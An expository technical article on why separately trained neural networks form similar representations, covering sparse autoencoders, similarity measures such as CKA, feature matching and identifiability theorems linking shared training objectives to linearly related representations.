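# Shared training objectives as a source of representational alignment between neural networks

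## Objectives, sparse features and how two networks are compared

A neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, through a stack of layers, each of which turns it into a vector, a list of numbers. Two networks trained separately from different random starting weights often arrange the same inputs in similar ways. Photographs whose vectors are close together in one network tend to have vectors that are close together in the other. One possible cause is a shared training objective, since similar internal descriptions of the input may suit networks that must solve similar problems. Similar training data, similar designs and a general tendency of capable networks to converge could also produce the resemblance. The cause matters to interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks and want findings about one network to hold for others.

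A network's *representation* of an input is the vector of activations at a chosen layer, where an activation is the number that one unit outputs. *Representational alignment* is the degree to which two networks represent the same inputs similarly, according to a stated measure. In AI safety, "alignment" usually means an AI system's agreement with human aims, which is a separate subject.

### Training objectives

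The *training objective* is the quantity that training optimises, and the *task* is what the network must predict from its inputs. Two networks can share an objective but have different tasks. For example, a network that sorts dog photographs by breed and one that sorts landscape photographs by type of scene may both minimise cross-entropy, the standard loss for choosing among labels, but they predict different labels. In the claim that a shared objective leads to shared representations, "shared objective" may mean only the same formula, or it may mean the same formula with the same targets, which is a much stronger condition.

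Image models offer the widest choice of objectives. Supervised classification rewards a high probability on the label that an annotator gave the image, and gives no reward for telling apart two images with the same label. Contrastive image-text training, used for CLIP and SigLIP, rewards placing an image's vector close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. Self-distillation rewards the network for giving one crop of an image the same output that a slowly updated copy of itself gives another crop. Masked reconstruction hides patches of the image and rewards predicting them accurately. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik and colleagues, 2025) puts methods of these last two kinds in one self-supervised group, meaning that they need neither labels nor captions. Developers also combine objectives. DINOv2, an image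 model from Meta, learns by self-distillation, and *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) points out that it also learns by predicting masked patches.

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most large ones learn by next-token prediction, in which the model is rewarded for giving a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The older model BERT learned by masked language modelling, which hides some tokens in a passage and trains the model to predict them from the words on both sides. Masked diffusion language models extend this method by varying how many tokens are hidden, from a few to nearly all. The trained model can then write a text by starting with every token hidden and filling them in over several rounds.

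### Superposition and sparse features

Comparing two representations unit by unit reveals little, because many units respond to several unrelated properties of the input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by supposing that networks store these properties, or features, as directions in activation space, and store more of them than the space has dimensions. If feature i has direction Wᵢ and strength xᵢ, the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … over all the features present.

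A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent many more than n features, but with some interference. When one feature is active, others that are not quite perpendicular to it look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues call this *superposition*. It is useful when features are sparse, because features that are rarely active rarely interfere with each other. They demonstrated it in a very small network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing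 in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A *sparse feature* is a direction in activation space that is active on few inputs and is meant to represent one property of the input. The qualifier "meant to" is needed because "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered several and were not confident in any of them. The one they had in mind while writing was a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. That definition is awkward here because it makes agreement between networks part of what "feature" means, and whether networks agree is the question in dispute.

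*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some features with a clear meaning have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) cites the months of the year, which form a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. A method that finds only directions will split such a circle into pieces, and may split it differently in two networks that both contain it.

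### Dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

A *dictionary* is a set of feature directions from which one can rebuild activations as sparse weighted sums. The usual tool for finding one is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active features. The common TopK version comes from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Let A be a table of activations with one row for each of n inputs and d columns, one per dimension. The SAE computes

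Z = TopK(W(A − b))

and rebuilds the activations as ZD, with the loss

SAE loss = ‖A − ZD‖²

An offset b is subtracted from each row of A, and the encoder W then gives the corresponding input m scores, one per feature. TopK keeps the K largest scores in each row and sets the others to zero. The resulting code Z records which features are active on which inputs and how strongly. Each of the m rows of the dictionary D is one feature direction. The double bars mean the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so the SAE loss is the total squared error. Gao and colleagues add the offset b back after decoding, while Thasarathan and colleagues leave it out and minimise the norm without squaring it.

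Earlier SAEs had no fixed K. Their loss included a penalty on the sum of the activations, which encouraged sparsity but also shrank every activation towards zero, and researchers had to tune the penalty's weight. TopK sets the number of active features directly. The dictionary normally has far more entries than the space has dimensions. Thasarathan and colleagues used 6,144 features for image models, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million on GPT-4.

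The SAE loss measures only reconstruction. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE with K = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own entry, and be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". At realistic sizes, the reconstruction is also incomplete. When they replaced the real activations inside GPT-4 with the output of their largest SAE, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A dictionary is thus one useful description of a representation among several possible ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that changing only the random seed changes part of the dictionary. Any overlap between the dictionaries of two networks should therefore be compared with the *seed baseline*, the overlap between dictionaries trained on the same network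 with different seeds.

### Comparing whole representations

Suppose that two networks process the same n inputs, and that X and Y hold the resulting representations, one row per input. The two tables may have different numbers of columns, and nobody knows which column of X, if any, corresponds to which column of Y. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoid the problem by first comparing the inputs with each other inside each network. The product XXᵀ is an n-by-n table of the similarities between all pairs of inputs according to the first network, and YYᵀ is the same table for the second. These tables always have the same size. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) is the cosine between them, after subtraction of each column's mean from X and Y, and in its linear form it reduces to

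CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating or uniformly scaling either representation leaves it unchanged, because rotation preserves the similarity of every pair and uniform scaling cancels out of the fraction. Other linear changes, such as stretching one direction, alter the score. Kornblith and colleagues wanted it to be sensitive to these changes. They proved that a measure invariant to every invertible linear change gives the same score to all full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, which makes it useless for wide layers and small samples. They also found that the directions with the most variance are similar across networks trained from different random starts, so relative scale is informative.

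This choice means that linear CKA can be low even when two networks hold the same information. Suppose X consists of two uncorrelated properties of equal variance, and Y holds the same properties with the first multiplied by three. Dividing that property by three recovers X exactly, yet linear CKA is only 0.78. With a hundred such properties, the score falls towards 0.1 as one of them is stretched further. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows more generally that unequal scaling, duplicated features and redundant features can all lower linear CKA between networks that share the same core of features, and that the score has no fixed minimum above zero. Linear CKA can also be misleadingly high. Directions with large variance dominate it, so two networks can score high by agreeing on a few of these while differing in many small ones. A sparse feature that is active on one input in ten thousand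 usually adds almost nothing to either table, so linear CKA is a poor measure of agreement on the rare features that make up most of a dictionary.

*Mutual nearest neighbours* is a more local measure. For each input, find its k closest neighbours among the other inputs according to the first network, do the same for the second network, and take the fraction of neighbours that appear in both sets. The score is the average of

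(number of shared neighbours) / k

over all inputs. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used k = 10 on 1,000 photographs to compare image models. They also compared image models with language models, by feeding a picture to one and its caption to the other and treating the pair as a single input. Two unrelated representations of 1,000 inputs would share about one neighbour in a hundred by this measure, according to a formula that Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, derive.

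Huh and colleagues switched to a nearest-neighbour score after CKA showed only a very weak trend in their data. They argue that the exact similarity of unrelated things, "such as an orange and Bill Gates", may not matter. That is reasonable, but it narrows the claim, because the neighbour score ignores distances, the order of the k neighbours and everything outside the set. Two networks might both put dogs near dogs and trucks near trucks but differ in whether dogs lie closer to trucks or to tulips. Their mutual nearest-neighbour score would then be high and their linear CKA could be low, without contradiction, because the two scores measure different things.

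### Matching individual features

Both scores give one number for a whole layer. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) object in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* that such scores do not identify which features two networks share. They also distinguish two meanings of "shared features". One is translation, which means that a researcher can use the networks' dictionaries to convert the first network's representations into the second's. The other is concept consistency, which means that the features themselves correspond one to one. Evidence of translation does not necessarily show concept consistency.

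Attempts at one-to-one matching are older than SAEs. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) paired individual neurons of separately trained networks, and also used looser methods that related one neuron to several. The same procedure can be used to match entries in two SAE dictionaries. The order of the entries is arbitrary, so the researcher must find out which entries in the two dictionaries correspond.

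Matching by *activation correlation* pairs features by how similarly they respond to the same inputs. Lan and colleagues ran the same text through two language models and recorded how strongly every SAE feature responded to every token. They then matched each feature of the first model to the feature of the second whose responses correlated with it most strongly. The method does not use feature directions, so it works for networks with quite different internal spaces. Because it needs shared inputs, Lan and colleagues compared only models that split text into tokens in the same way. Every feature of the first model gets a partner, even if the best match is poor, and several can get the same one. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and padding, kept only those with a keyword in common among their five strongest tokens, and for their main results also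 dropped duplicate partners. This filtering raised their similarity scores considerably, and their results describe the features that remained, not the two full dictionaries.

The other common procedure compares decoder vectors, the rows of D. It computes the cosine between every vector in the first dictionary and every vector in the second, then uses the *Hungarian algorithm* to pair features one to one so that the average cosine is as high as possible. This algorithm also pairs features that have no real counterpart, so a threshold is needed to separate good pairs from the rest. Paulo and Belrose matched encoder vectors as well as decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. A simpler alternative matches each feature to its nearest vector in the other dictionary, even if several features get the same match.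 In Paulo and Belrose's data, this gave nearly the same count as one-to-one matching.

Paulo and Belrose could use cosines because their SAEs described the same layer of the same network. A cosine compares each number in one vector with the number in the same position in the other, which makes sense only if both vectors use the same axes. Two networks generally have different axes, and often their spaces differ even in size. The small language models Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m have 512 and 768 dimensions, so no cosine between their vectors exists. Networks of equal size can also have different axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying an invertible linear map M to a representation, and its inverse M⁻¹ to the weights that read from it, produces a network with identical behaviour and different axes. In two dimensions, a quarter turn gives every feature a cosine of zero with its own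 copy. In 512 dimensions, a random rotation leaves nearly all such cosines between −0.1 and 0.1.

This freedom is greatest in places such as the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Where a layer applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, the units become special directions, which is one reason matching neurons can work. Measurements on residual streams fit this argument. *SharedSAE* (2026) reports that when each raw dimension of one language model could pick its best match in another, the typical correlation was only 0.14. In the LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal*, an independent researcher compared two transformers with the same architecture and task but different seeds, and found that their residual streams seemed to be related by a random rotation. The researcher lists the randomness of that rotation among the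 results most in need of scrutiny.

Before taking cosines, a researcher has to map one space to the other, usually by fitting a linear map on inputs that both networks have processed. The fit is never perfect, and its error affects any cosine computed afterwards. In *SharedSAE*, a map of this kind explained about 61 per cent of the variance on average across pairs of language models. Lan and colleagues instead paired features by activation and tested whether the *relations* among the paired decoder vectors were similar, using measures that ignore rotation. A third option is to train one SAE on both networks from the start. A *crosscoder* does this with a shared code and a separate decoder for each network, so the features do not need to be matched afterwards.

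*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that even within a single space, the criteria of direction and activation don't constrain each other, including when both SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly. Two features can point in the same direction but respond to different inputs, or respond to the same inputs but point in different directions. The paper adds a third criterion, the change in the network's output when the feature's contribution is removed. A claim that two networks share some percentage of their features therefore means little without the criterion and the threshold.

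### Four explanations

One candidate explanation for similar representations is that similar training objectives place similar demands on networks' outputs, which leads the networks to learn similar internal features. If so, changing the objective while keeping the data and design fixed should make two networks less alike. The main rival explanation is general convergence. In its best-known form, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, networks approach a shared statistical model of reality even when their objectives, data and types of input differ. Similarity should then rise with capability, and differences in objective should matter less as networks become more capable.

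Shared data is a more modest explanation. Two networks trained on the same photographs may have learned the same regularities whatever their objectives. If so, changing the data should make their representations differ more than changing the objective does. Architecture may contribute too, since processing images in square patches, or text strictly from left to right, makes some features easier to compute than others.

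These explanations can all be partly true, and some are hard to separate even in principle. An objective acts only through data, so next-token prediction rewards different knowledge on English prose than on computer code, even though the formula is the same. Convergence may itself work through objectives, if broad ones leave room for few good solutions. In practice, contrastive image-text training requires captions and classification requires labels, so changing the objective usually changes the dataset too. Ciernik and colleagues sorted 64 image models by objective, training data, architecture and size, and acknowledged that these attributes are often correlated across models. Comparing ready-made models can show that those with the same objective resemble each other more, but attributing the difference to the objective requires training networks that differ in the objective and in as little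 else as possible.

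## Why a shared objective can fix a representation up to a linear map

### Hard tasks and few solutions

Intuitively, a shared objective constrains networks more when the task is hard. Many different networks can tell bright photographs from dark ones, since almost any average over the pixels will do. Far fewer can name a thousand kinds of object in any pose and lighting, so two that can are more likely to work alike. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call this the *contravariance principle*: among networks of a given size, the harder the task, the less the solutions vary. The principle offers a reason why artificial networks trained on demanding tasks come to resemble brains.

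The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* tested the idea on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The researchers trained 50 networks on each of a set of tasks covering memory, integration, pattern generation and decision-making, and stopped training each network shortly after it reached a fixed level of error. Networks trained on harder tasks had more similar internal dynamics and behaved more similarly on unfamiliar inputs, but their weights differed more. *Contravariance Theory* attributes the difference in weights to the fact that many sets of weights can implement the same computation, because units can be reordered, rescaled or left unused.

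Training networks on the same hard task does not guarantee that they will form similar representations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes small networks trained to answer yes-or-no questions about binary vectors. The answer was a linear function of the input for easy questions and a highly nonlinear one for hard questions. The researchers measured how similarly each network represented different inputs, then compared these measurements across networks. Networks trained on the same hard question were not particularly similar. Networks trained on the same several hard questions even resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy questions about the same inputs.

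Lampinen and colleagues explain this with the XOR function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute it using several different sets of intermediate boundaries. Each set discards different information, so no function, linear or otherwise, can convert one representation into another with full accuracy. A task can therefore be hard to compute and still leave a network much freedom in how it represents the inputs. The theory of *identifiability* makes the argument stricter by specifying how much a task constrains the representation. A family of models is identifiable if all members that fit a distribution equally well have the same representation, up to a stated class of transformations.

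### From equal predictions to a linear map

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that give each possible output y for an input x the probability

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. The vector f(x) is the network's representation of the input just before its final linear layer, and g(y) is a vector that the network learns for output y. Both have M dimensions. In a classifier the outputs are labels, and in GPT-2 they are tokens. The formula also fits BERT, as well as contrastive methods that pick the true partner of an image patch out of a set of distractors.

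Two networks of this form learn from the same data with the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when a network's probabilities equal the true ones. If both networks reach that minimum, then p₁(y|x) = p₂(y|x) for every input x and output y. The proof uses the objective only to establish this equality, and the remaining steps are algebra.

Choose one output y₀ as a reference and divide the probability of any other output by the probability of y₀. The sum in the denominator is the same for both outputs, so it cancels. Taking the logarithm leaves

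log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = (g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x)

The left side depends only on the probabilities, which are equal in the two networks. The right sides must therefore be equal too:

(g₁(y) − g₁(y₀))·f₁(x) = (g₂(y) − g₂(y₀))·f₂(x)

Each output y other than the reference gives one equation of this kind. Take M of them, and write the M difference vectors of network 1 as the columns of a square matrix L₁, and those of network 2 as the columns of L₂. The equations then combine into

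L₁ᵀ f₁(x) = L₂ᵀ f₂(x)

Both sides are the same list of M log ratios. If L₁ and L₂ are invertible, multiplying by the inverse of L₁ᵀ gives

f₁(x) = A f₂(x), with A = (L₁ᵀ)⁻¹ L₂ᵀ

The matrix A is invertible and does not depend on x, so a single linear map converts the second network's representation of every input into the first's. Roeder and colleagues call this property linear identifiability.

Suppose M is 2 and the labels are cat, dog and truck, with cat as the reference. In network 1, the difference vectors for dog and truck are (1, 0) and (0, 1). In network 2, they are (2, 0) and (1, 1). For some photograph, the log ratio of dog to cat is 3, and that of truck to cat is 1. Network 1 can produce these values only if it represents the photograph as (3, 1), and network 2 only if it represents it as (1.5, −0.5). Doubling network 2's first number gives 3, and adding its two numbers gives 1,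 which together make network 1's vector. The same two operations convert network 2's vector into network 1's for every photograph. The label vectors can differ between networks, but once they are fixed, the log ratios determine f(x) completely.

### How many outputs the proof needs

The inversion requires M linearly independent difference vectors, which means none is a weighted sum of the others. Roeder and colleagues call this the *diversity condition*. A classifier with K labels has at most K − 1 independent differences, so it needs at least M + 1 labels. With enough outputs, the condition is easy to meet, because vectors that start from random values are almost never exactly dependent.

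Language models usually meet this condition easily. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, while its representations have at most a few thousand dimensions. Image classifiers often do not. ImageNet, the standard dataset for training them, has 1,000 labels, and the ResNet-50 network has 2,048 dimensions before its final layer. The labels provide at most 999 independent differences, so even identical predictions leave at least 1,049 of those dimensions undetermined. A common vision transformer with 768 dimensions can meet the condition on the same labels.

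This also accounts for much of what Lampinen and colleagues observed. A yes-or-no question has two outputs and therefore one log ratio. If two networks give the same output probabilities, this determines only one direction in the layer before the output and leaves the others free. How much of the representation is fixed depends on the number of independent things the network must predict, which can be small even in a hard task.

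Roeder and colleagues tested the theorem with *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA), which finds the linear transformations that make two representations correlate as strongly as possible. The average correlation is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the representations. In a simulation built to satisfy every assumption, with 18 labels and a two-dimensional representation, the average rose to nearly 1 after about 4,000 training steps. They then trained pairs of contrastive networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where training was not guaranteed to reach the optimum. Linear similarity increased over the course of training, and also with the amount of data and the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192.

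They also compared the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The models were much more similar in the last hidden layer, to which the theorem applies, than in three earlier layers. This result fits the theory only loosely, because the models have different widths and no invertible square matrix can relate their representations. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the objective, because the models come from one family with the same design and the same kind of training text.

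### Recovering the sources of the data

The theorem of Roeder and colleagues relates two networks to each other, while other results relate a network to the process that produced its data. These other results assume that an unknown function produces every input x from a short list of hidden variables z, called latents. For a photograph, the latents might be the position, size and colour of an object and the direction of the light. If two networks each recover z up to a linear map, they also agree with each other up to a linear map.

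Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, prove such a result for InfoNCE, a widely used family of contrastive losses. Here the two inputs that belong together, called a positive pair, are often two altered versions of one image, and the network compares them with unrelated inputs. The theorem rests on several assumptions about the data:

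- The latents lie on a sphere and are spread evenly over it.
- Given one member of a positive pair, the other follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a normal distribution wrapped onto a sphere. Its density is proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), where z and z̃ are the two sets of latents and a higher κ means a closer pair.
- The function from latents to inputs never gives the same input for two different sets of latents.

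The network must also be flexible enough to reach the minimum of the loss, and the number of unrelated examples in each comparison must tend to infinity.

The proof first shows that, as the number of unrelated examples grows, the contrastive loss approaches a cross-entropy between the true distribution of positive pairs and the one implied by the network's dot products. At the minimum the two distributions are equal, so the dot product of any two representations equals the dot product of their latents, up to a constant. A map between spheres that preserves dot products up to a constant must be a rotation or reflection with a uniform change of scale, so the network has recovered the latents up to an orthogonal map. This is tighter than the result of Roeder and colleagues, which allows a general linear map. Two networks that satisfied the orthogonal result exactly would have a linear CKA of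 1.

The second assumption is the least realistic. A von Mises–Fisher distribution has the same spread in all directions, so positive pairs would have to differ as much in the object's identity as in its colour or position. In practice, engineers choose alterations that change the crop and colour but keep the object. Zimmermann and colleagues accept that real data are unlikely to match the assumed distribution, but report that networks still recovered the latents approximately even when the data severely violated the assumptions. Their tests include a benchmark of rendered three-dimensional objects with shadows and varied lighting, for which they adapted the loss to how the data were generated.

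Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) extend the approach to ordinary classification in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*. They assume that each class has a central vector on the sphere, that these vectors are numerous and well spread out, and that the latents of each example follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around the vector of its class. If a network with a linear final layer then minimises cross-entropy on the class labels, its representation is a linear function of the latents. This is surprising because a class label indicates only roughly where an example lies, while the representation captures its exact position, including differences between members of the same class.

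This is because the classes overlap. Under these assumptions, and if the classes are equally common, the true log ratio between two classes is κ(v₁ − v₂)·z, a linear function of the latents. To predict the probabilities correctly, the network must represent how far each example lies towards every other class, and with enough classes those distances determine z. The argument is the same as in the cat, dog and truck case, with the latents in place of a second network.

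In simulations with five latents and 100 classes, a linear map from the network's representation explained 99.8 per cent of the variance in the latents. The figure fell to 82.1 per cent with 20 latents, and to 65.5 per cent when the examples were packed five times more tightly around their class centres. Tighter packing makes the labels more certain and the log ratios harder to learn from samples. The figure was 85.4 per cent when a Laplace distribution replaced the assumed one and 99.6 per cent when a normal distribution did, so the result does not depend entirely on the distribution's exact form.

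Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks on rendered images with known latents. They trained a convolutional network only to classify the object's category in the Shapes 3D dataset, and a linear readout of its representation predicted the object's size with a correlation of 0.99. The same readout from raw pixels reached 0.21. For ImageNet, they used human annotations of properties such as shape and texture, and a linear readout detected most of these at better than chance. The ImageNet result is weaker support because the annotations are probably not the true latents, and it shows only that the information is present. A representation with 2,048 dimensions may linearly encode a dozen latents along with much other information, which may differ between networks.

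### Linear equivalence and low CKA

An invertible linear map can make a representation look very different. Suppose one network represents four inputs as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a second network stretches the first axis tenfold, representing them as (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If the second network also divides the first coordinate of every output vector g(y) by ten, the dot products f(x)·g(y) do not change, so the two networks have identical predictions and loss.

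The columns of both tables already have a mean of zero, so linear CKA follows directly from the formula. Write X for the first table and Y for the second. Then XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 200 and 2, and YᵀX has 20 and 2, with zeros elsewhere. The score is

CKA = (20² + 2²) / (√(2² + 2²) × √(200² + 2²)) = 404 / 565.7 ≈ 0.71

The shared objective has fixed the representation up to a linear map, which is all the theorem guarantees, and the score is still well below 1. Stretching the axis further would barely lower the score, which cannot fall below 1/√2, or about 0.707, while the first network gives both axes equal weight. If the first network instead stretches its second axis tenfold and the second network stretches its first axis tenfold, the score is 800/40,004, or about 0.02. Someone who saw only that score would conclude that the networks had almost nothing in common.

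Nielsen and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should be invariant to transformations that leave a model's distribution unchanged, which for these models are a class of invertible linear maps. Linear CKA is invariant to only some of these maps, so a low score does not refute linear identifiability. A high CCA score does not show that the same properties are equally prominent in both networks. The choice of measure therefore depends on the claim being tested. For sparse features, the linear map is less of an obstacle because it turns every sum of feature directions in one network into a sum of feature directions in the other. However, the networks share a dictionary only if the decomposition into features is also unique.

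### Nearly equal distributions

The proof requires an exact match, but no trained network matches the true probabilities exactly. Nielsen and colleagues asked whether two models with nearly the same distribution must have nearly the same representation up to a linear map. They measured the difference between distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p₁/p₂) weighted by p₁. This is the natural choice because a model's cross-entropy exceeds its minimum by exactly the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's.

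They proved that a small KL divergence between two networks' outputs does not guarantee that their representations are close to linearly related. The proof of linear identifiability uses the log ratio of every output equally, whereas KL divergence weights each output by its probability. Suppose one network gives the label "truck" a probability of one in a million for a photograph of a cat, and another gives it one in a billion. Their log ratios differ by about 6.9, which is a large change in the equation for f(x), but the difference adds only about 0.000006 to the divergence, so training puts almost no pressure on the networks to correct it.

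Their counterexample uses this freedom. In the first model, every output vector has the same length, and each input's representation lies closest in angle to the vector of its correct label. The second model has the same set of output vectors but assigns them to different labels, and each cluster of inputs lies near its label's new vector. For example, truck might lie between car and ship in one model and between cat and frog in the other. As the output vectors grow longer, both models give the correct labels probabilities that approach 1, so the divergence between the models tends to zero. The clusters stay where they are, and no linear map can turn one model's arrangement into the other's. In a simulation, lengthening the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average CCA correlation never rose above 0.001.

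As a corollary, if every input in a dataset has exactly one label, as is usual in image classification, two models can bring their cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero and still have representations that are far from linearly related. Reizinger and colleagues rule this out by assuming that classes overlap and that the network reaches the exact minimum. Next-token prediction may be less prone to this problem, since several continuations of a sentence are often plausible and the network must learn their relative probabilities. But Nielsen and colleagues point out that usually only a few tokens out of tens of thousands are plausible at any one point.

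A milder version of the problem occurs in real training. Two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but an average CCA correlation of only 0.55. In one, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other between automobiles and horses. The example shows that equal performance does not ensure similar representations. It is weaker evidence about networks with nearly equal distributions, because the divergence between these two was about 1.1. The networks also had only two dimensions for ten classes. With hundreds of dimensions, trucks can be close to automobiles, ships and buses at once, and the order of the clusters matters less.

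Nielsen and colleagues then constructed a distance between distributions that does guarantee similar representations when it is small. It compares the logarithms of the two models' probabilities, after rescaling, and takes the largest variation in their difference across inputs and across outputs, so an unlikely output counts as much as a likely one. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions and a dissimilarity of 0 is a perfect match. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is about 0.00065 for a representation of 768 dimensions. The distances between the CIFAR-10 networks were too large for the bound to be informative, even though their representations had only two dimensions.

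Standard training does not minimise this distance, so the objective alone cannot explain why trained networks end up close by this measure. Something else, perhaps network size, must lead them to similar solutions among the many with nearly the same loss. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, to classify points in a plane, and kept those with an accuracy above 90 per cent. Wider networks had closer distributions and more similar representations. Roeder and colleagues saw a similar effect of width on CIFAR-10. In both studies the objective stayed the same while the similarity changed with the network, so some of the similarity comes from how large networks learn.

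### Earlier layers

Linear identifiability applies to the layer just before the output, where the formula for p(y|x) holds. Interpretability researchers mostly study middle layers, and Nielsen and colleagues describe extending the result to these layers as an open problem. *Contravariance Theory* offers a way to do so, under further conditions, for networks that alternate linear layers with a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

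One of its theorems concerns two networks that are related by a linear map, possibly with a constant shift, just before a ReLU step and by another such map at the next layer. Each ReLU unit bends its network's function at the point where the unit's input crosses zero, and a linear map cannot move or erase a bend. The bends in the two networks must therefore coincide, so every unit that the task uses in one network has a counterpart in the other, up to a change of scale. The paper gives a precise version of the contravariance principle by defining a task's difficulty as the smallest number m of such units that a layer needs to solve it. In a layer of d units, at least a fraction m/d must then match one to one.

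Another theorem shows that if two networks agree up to a linear map at a late layer, and neither has redundant units, then with probability one they also agree up to a linear map at the layer before, and so on back through the network. The paper calls this zippering. It cites measurements by Thobani and colleagues on networks trained to classify ImageNet from different random starts. A linear map related the networks fairly well before each nonlinear step and much less well after it, but the fit improved again after the next linear layer.

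When networks agree only approximately, the guarantee weakens with each layer, because the error at the late layer is multiplied by a constant for every layer it crosses. *Contravariance Theory* does not calculate these constants for any real network, and in a deep network the bound could easily become too loose to guarantee anything. The assumption that no units are redundant is also doubtful for large trained networks, and "probability zero" refers to parameters drawn at random, whereas training selects them. The paper lists both issues as future work. For transformers, it finds that a linear match can spread back through the residual stream, but that one-to-one matches arise only inside the attention and feed-forward blocks.

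### Different objectives, and the role of the data

The theorem of Roeder and colleagues applies only to two networks that produce the same probabilities. If one network sorts dogs by breed and another sorts photographs by type of scene, they have no outputs in common, so the equations that link f₁ to f₂ cannot be written. In that case the theorem does not imply either that their representations match up to a linear map or that they differ.

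The same algebra shows what agreement would require. Let r₁(x) be the list of log ratios that the first task requires for input x, and r₂(x) the list for the second. With enough outputs in each task, f₁(x) is an invertible linear map of r₁(x), and f₂(x) is one of r₂(x). A linear map therefore relates the two representations exactly when one relates the two lists. This condition can fail even for closely related tasks. If the second task merges "spaniel" and "terrier" into "dog", the probability of "dog" is the sum of two probabilities, and the logarithm of a sum is not a linear function of the separate log ratios.

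Two networks trained on different tasks would also agree up to a linear map if the log ratios of both tasks are linear functions of the same latents, because each network would recover those latents up to a linear map. Reizinger and colleagues make this assumption, which is why they can conclude that an "(almost) arbitrary classification task" is enough to recover the latents. They proved it for two kinds of labels on the same data. One is the class of each example, and the other is an arbitrary number unique to each example, which requires no human labelling. In comparable simulations with five latents, both kinds of training recovered about 99 per cent of the variance or more.

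In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) cite identifiability results for unsupervised, self-supervised and supervised objectives. In each case, representations converge at the optimum if the data are generated in a suitable way. They suggest that similar representations may ultimately come from structure that datasets share, which is close to the claim that representations converge whatever the objective.

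The objective still matters here because it affects which latents can be recovered from the data. In contrastive learning, the distribution of positive pairs is an assumption about the data, but engineers create it when they choose how to alter the images. If they change the colours at random, the loss rewards the network for ignoring colour, so its representation of colour will not match that of a classifier trained to name colours. The choice of labels has a similar effect. If the classes do not vary along some latent, their log ratios do not depend on it, so the diversity condition fails in that direction and the network can discard that latent.

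The proofs require two models to share the conditional distribution p(y|x), which the objective and the data determine together. Two classifiers trained on the same images and labels share everything the proofs require. The theorems do not link a next-token predictor trained on English with one trained on computer code. They also do not cover several common objectives for image models. Masked reconstruction usually passes the representation through several more layers to predict pixel values, rather than comparing it with a list of possible outputs. In self-distillation, the target is the output of another network that also changes during training, so two separately trained models have no fixed distribution that both must match.

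*Contravariance Theory* contrasts its theorems, which concern two solutions to the same task, with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which concerns solutions to different tasks in the same world. The paper expects much less agreement between solutions to different tasks but doesn't prove this. If it is right, two networks with the same targets should resemble each other more than two networks that share only their inputs, even when all of them are large and capable.

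## From matching representations to matching dictionaries

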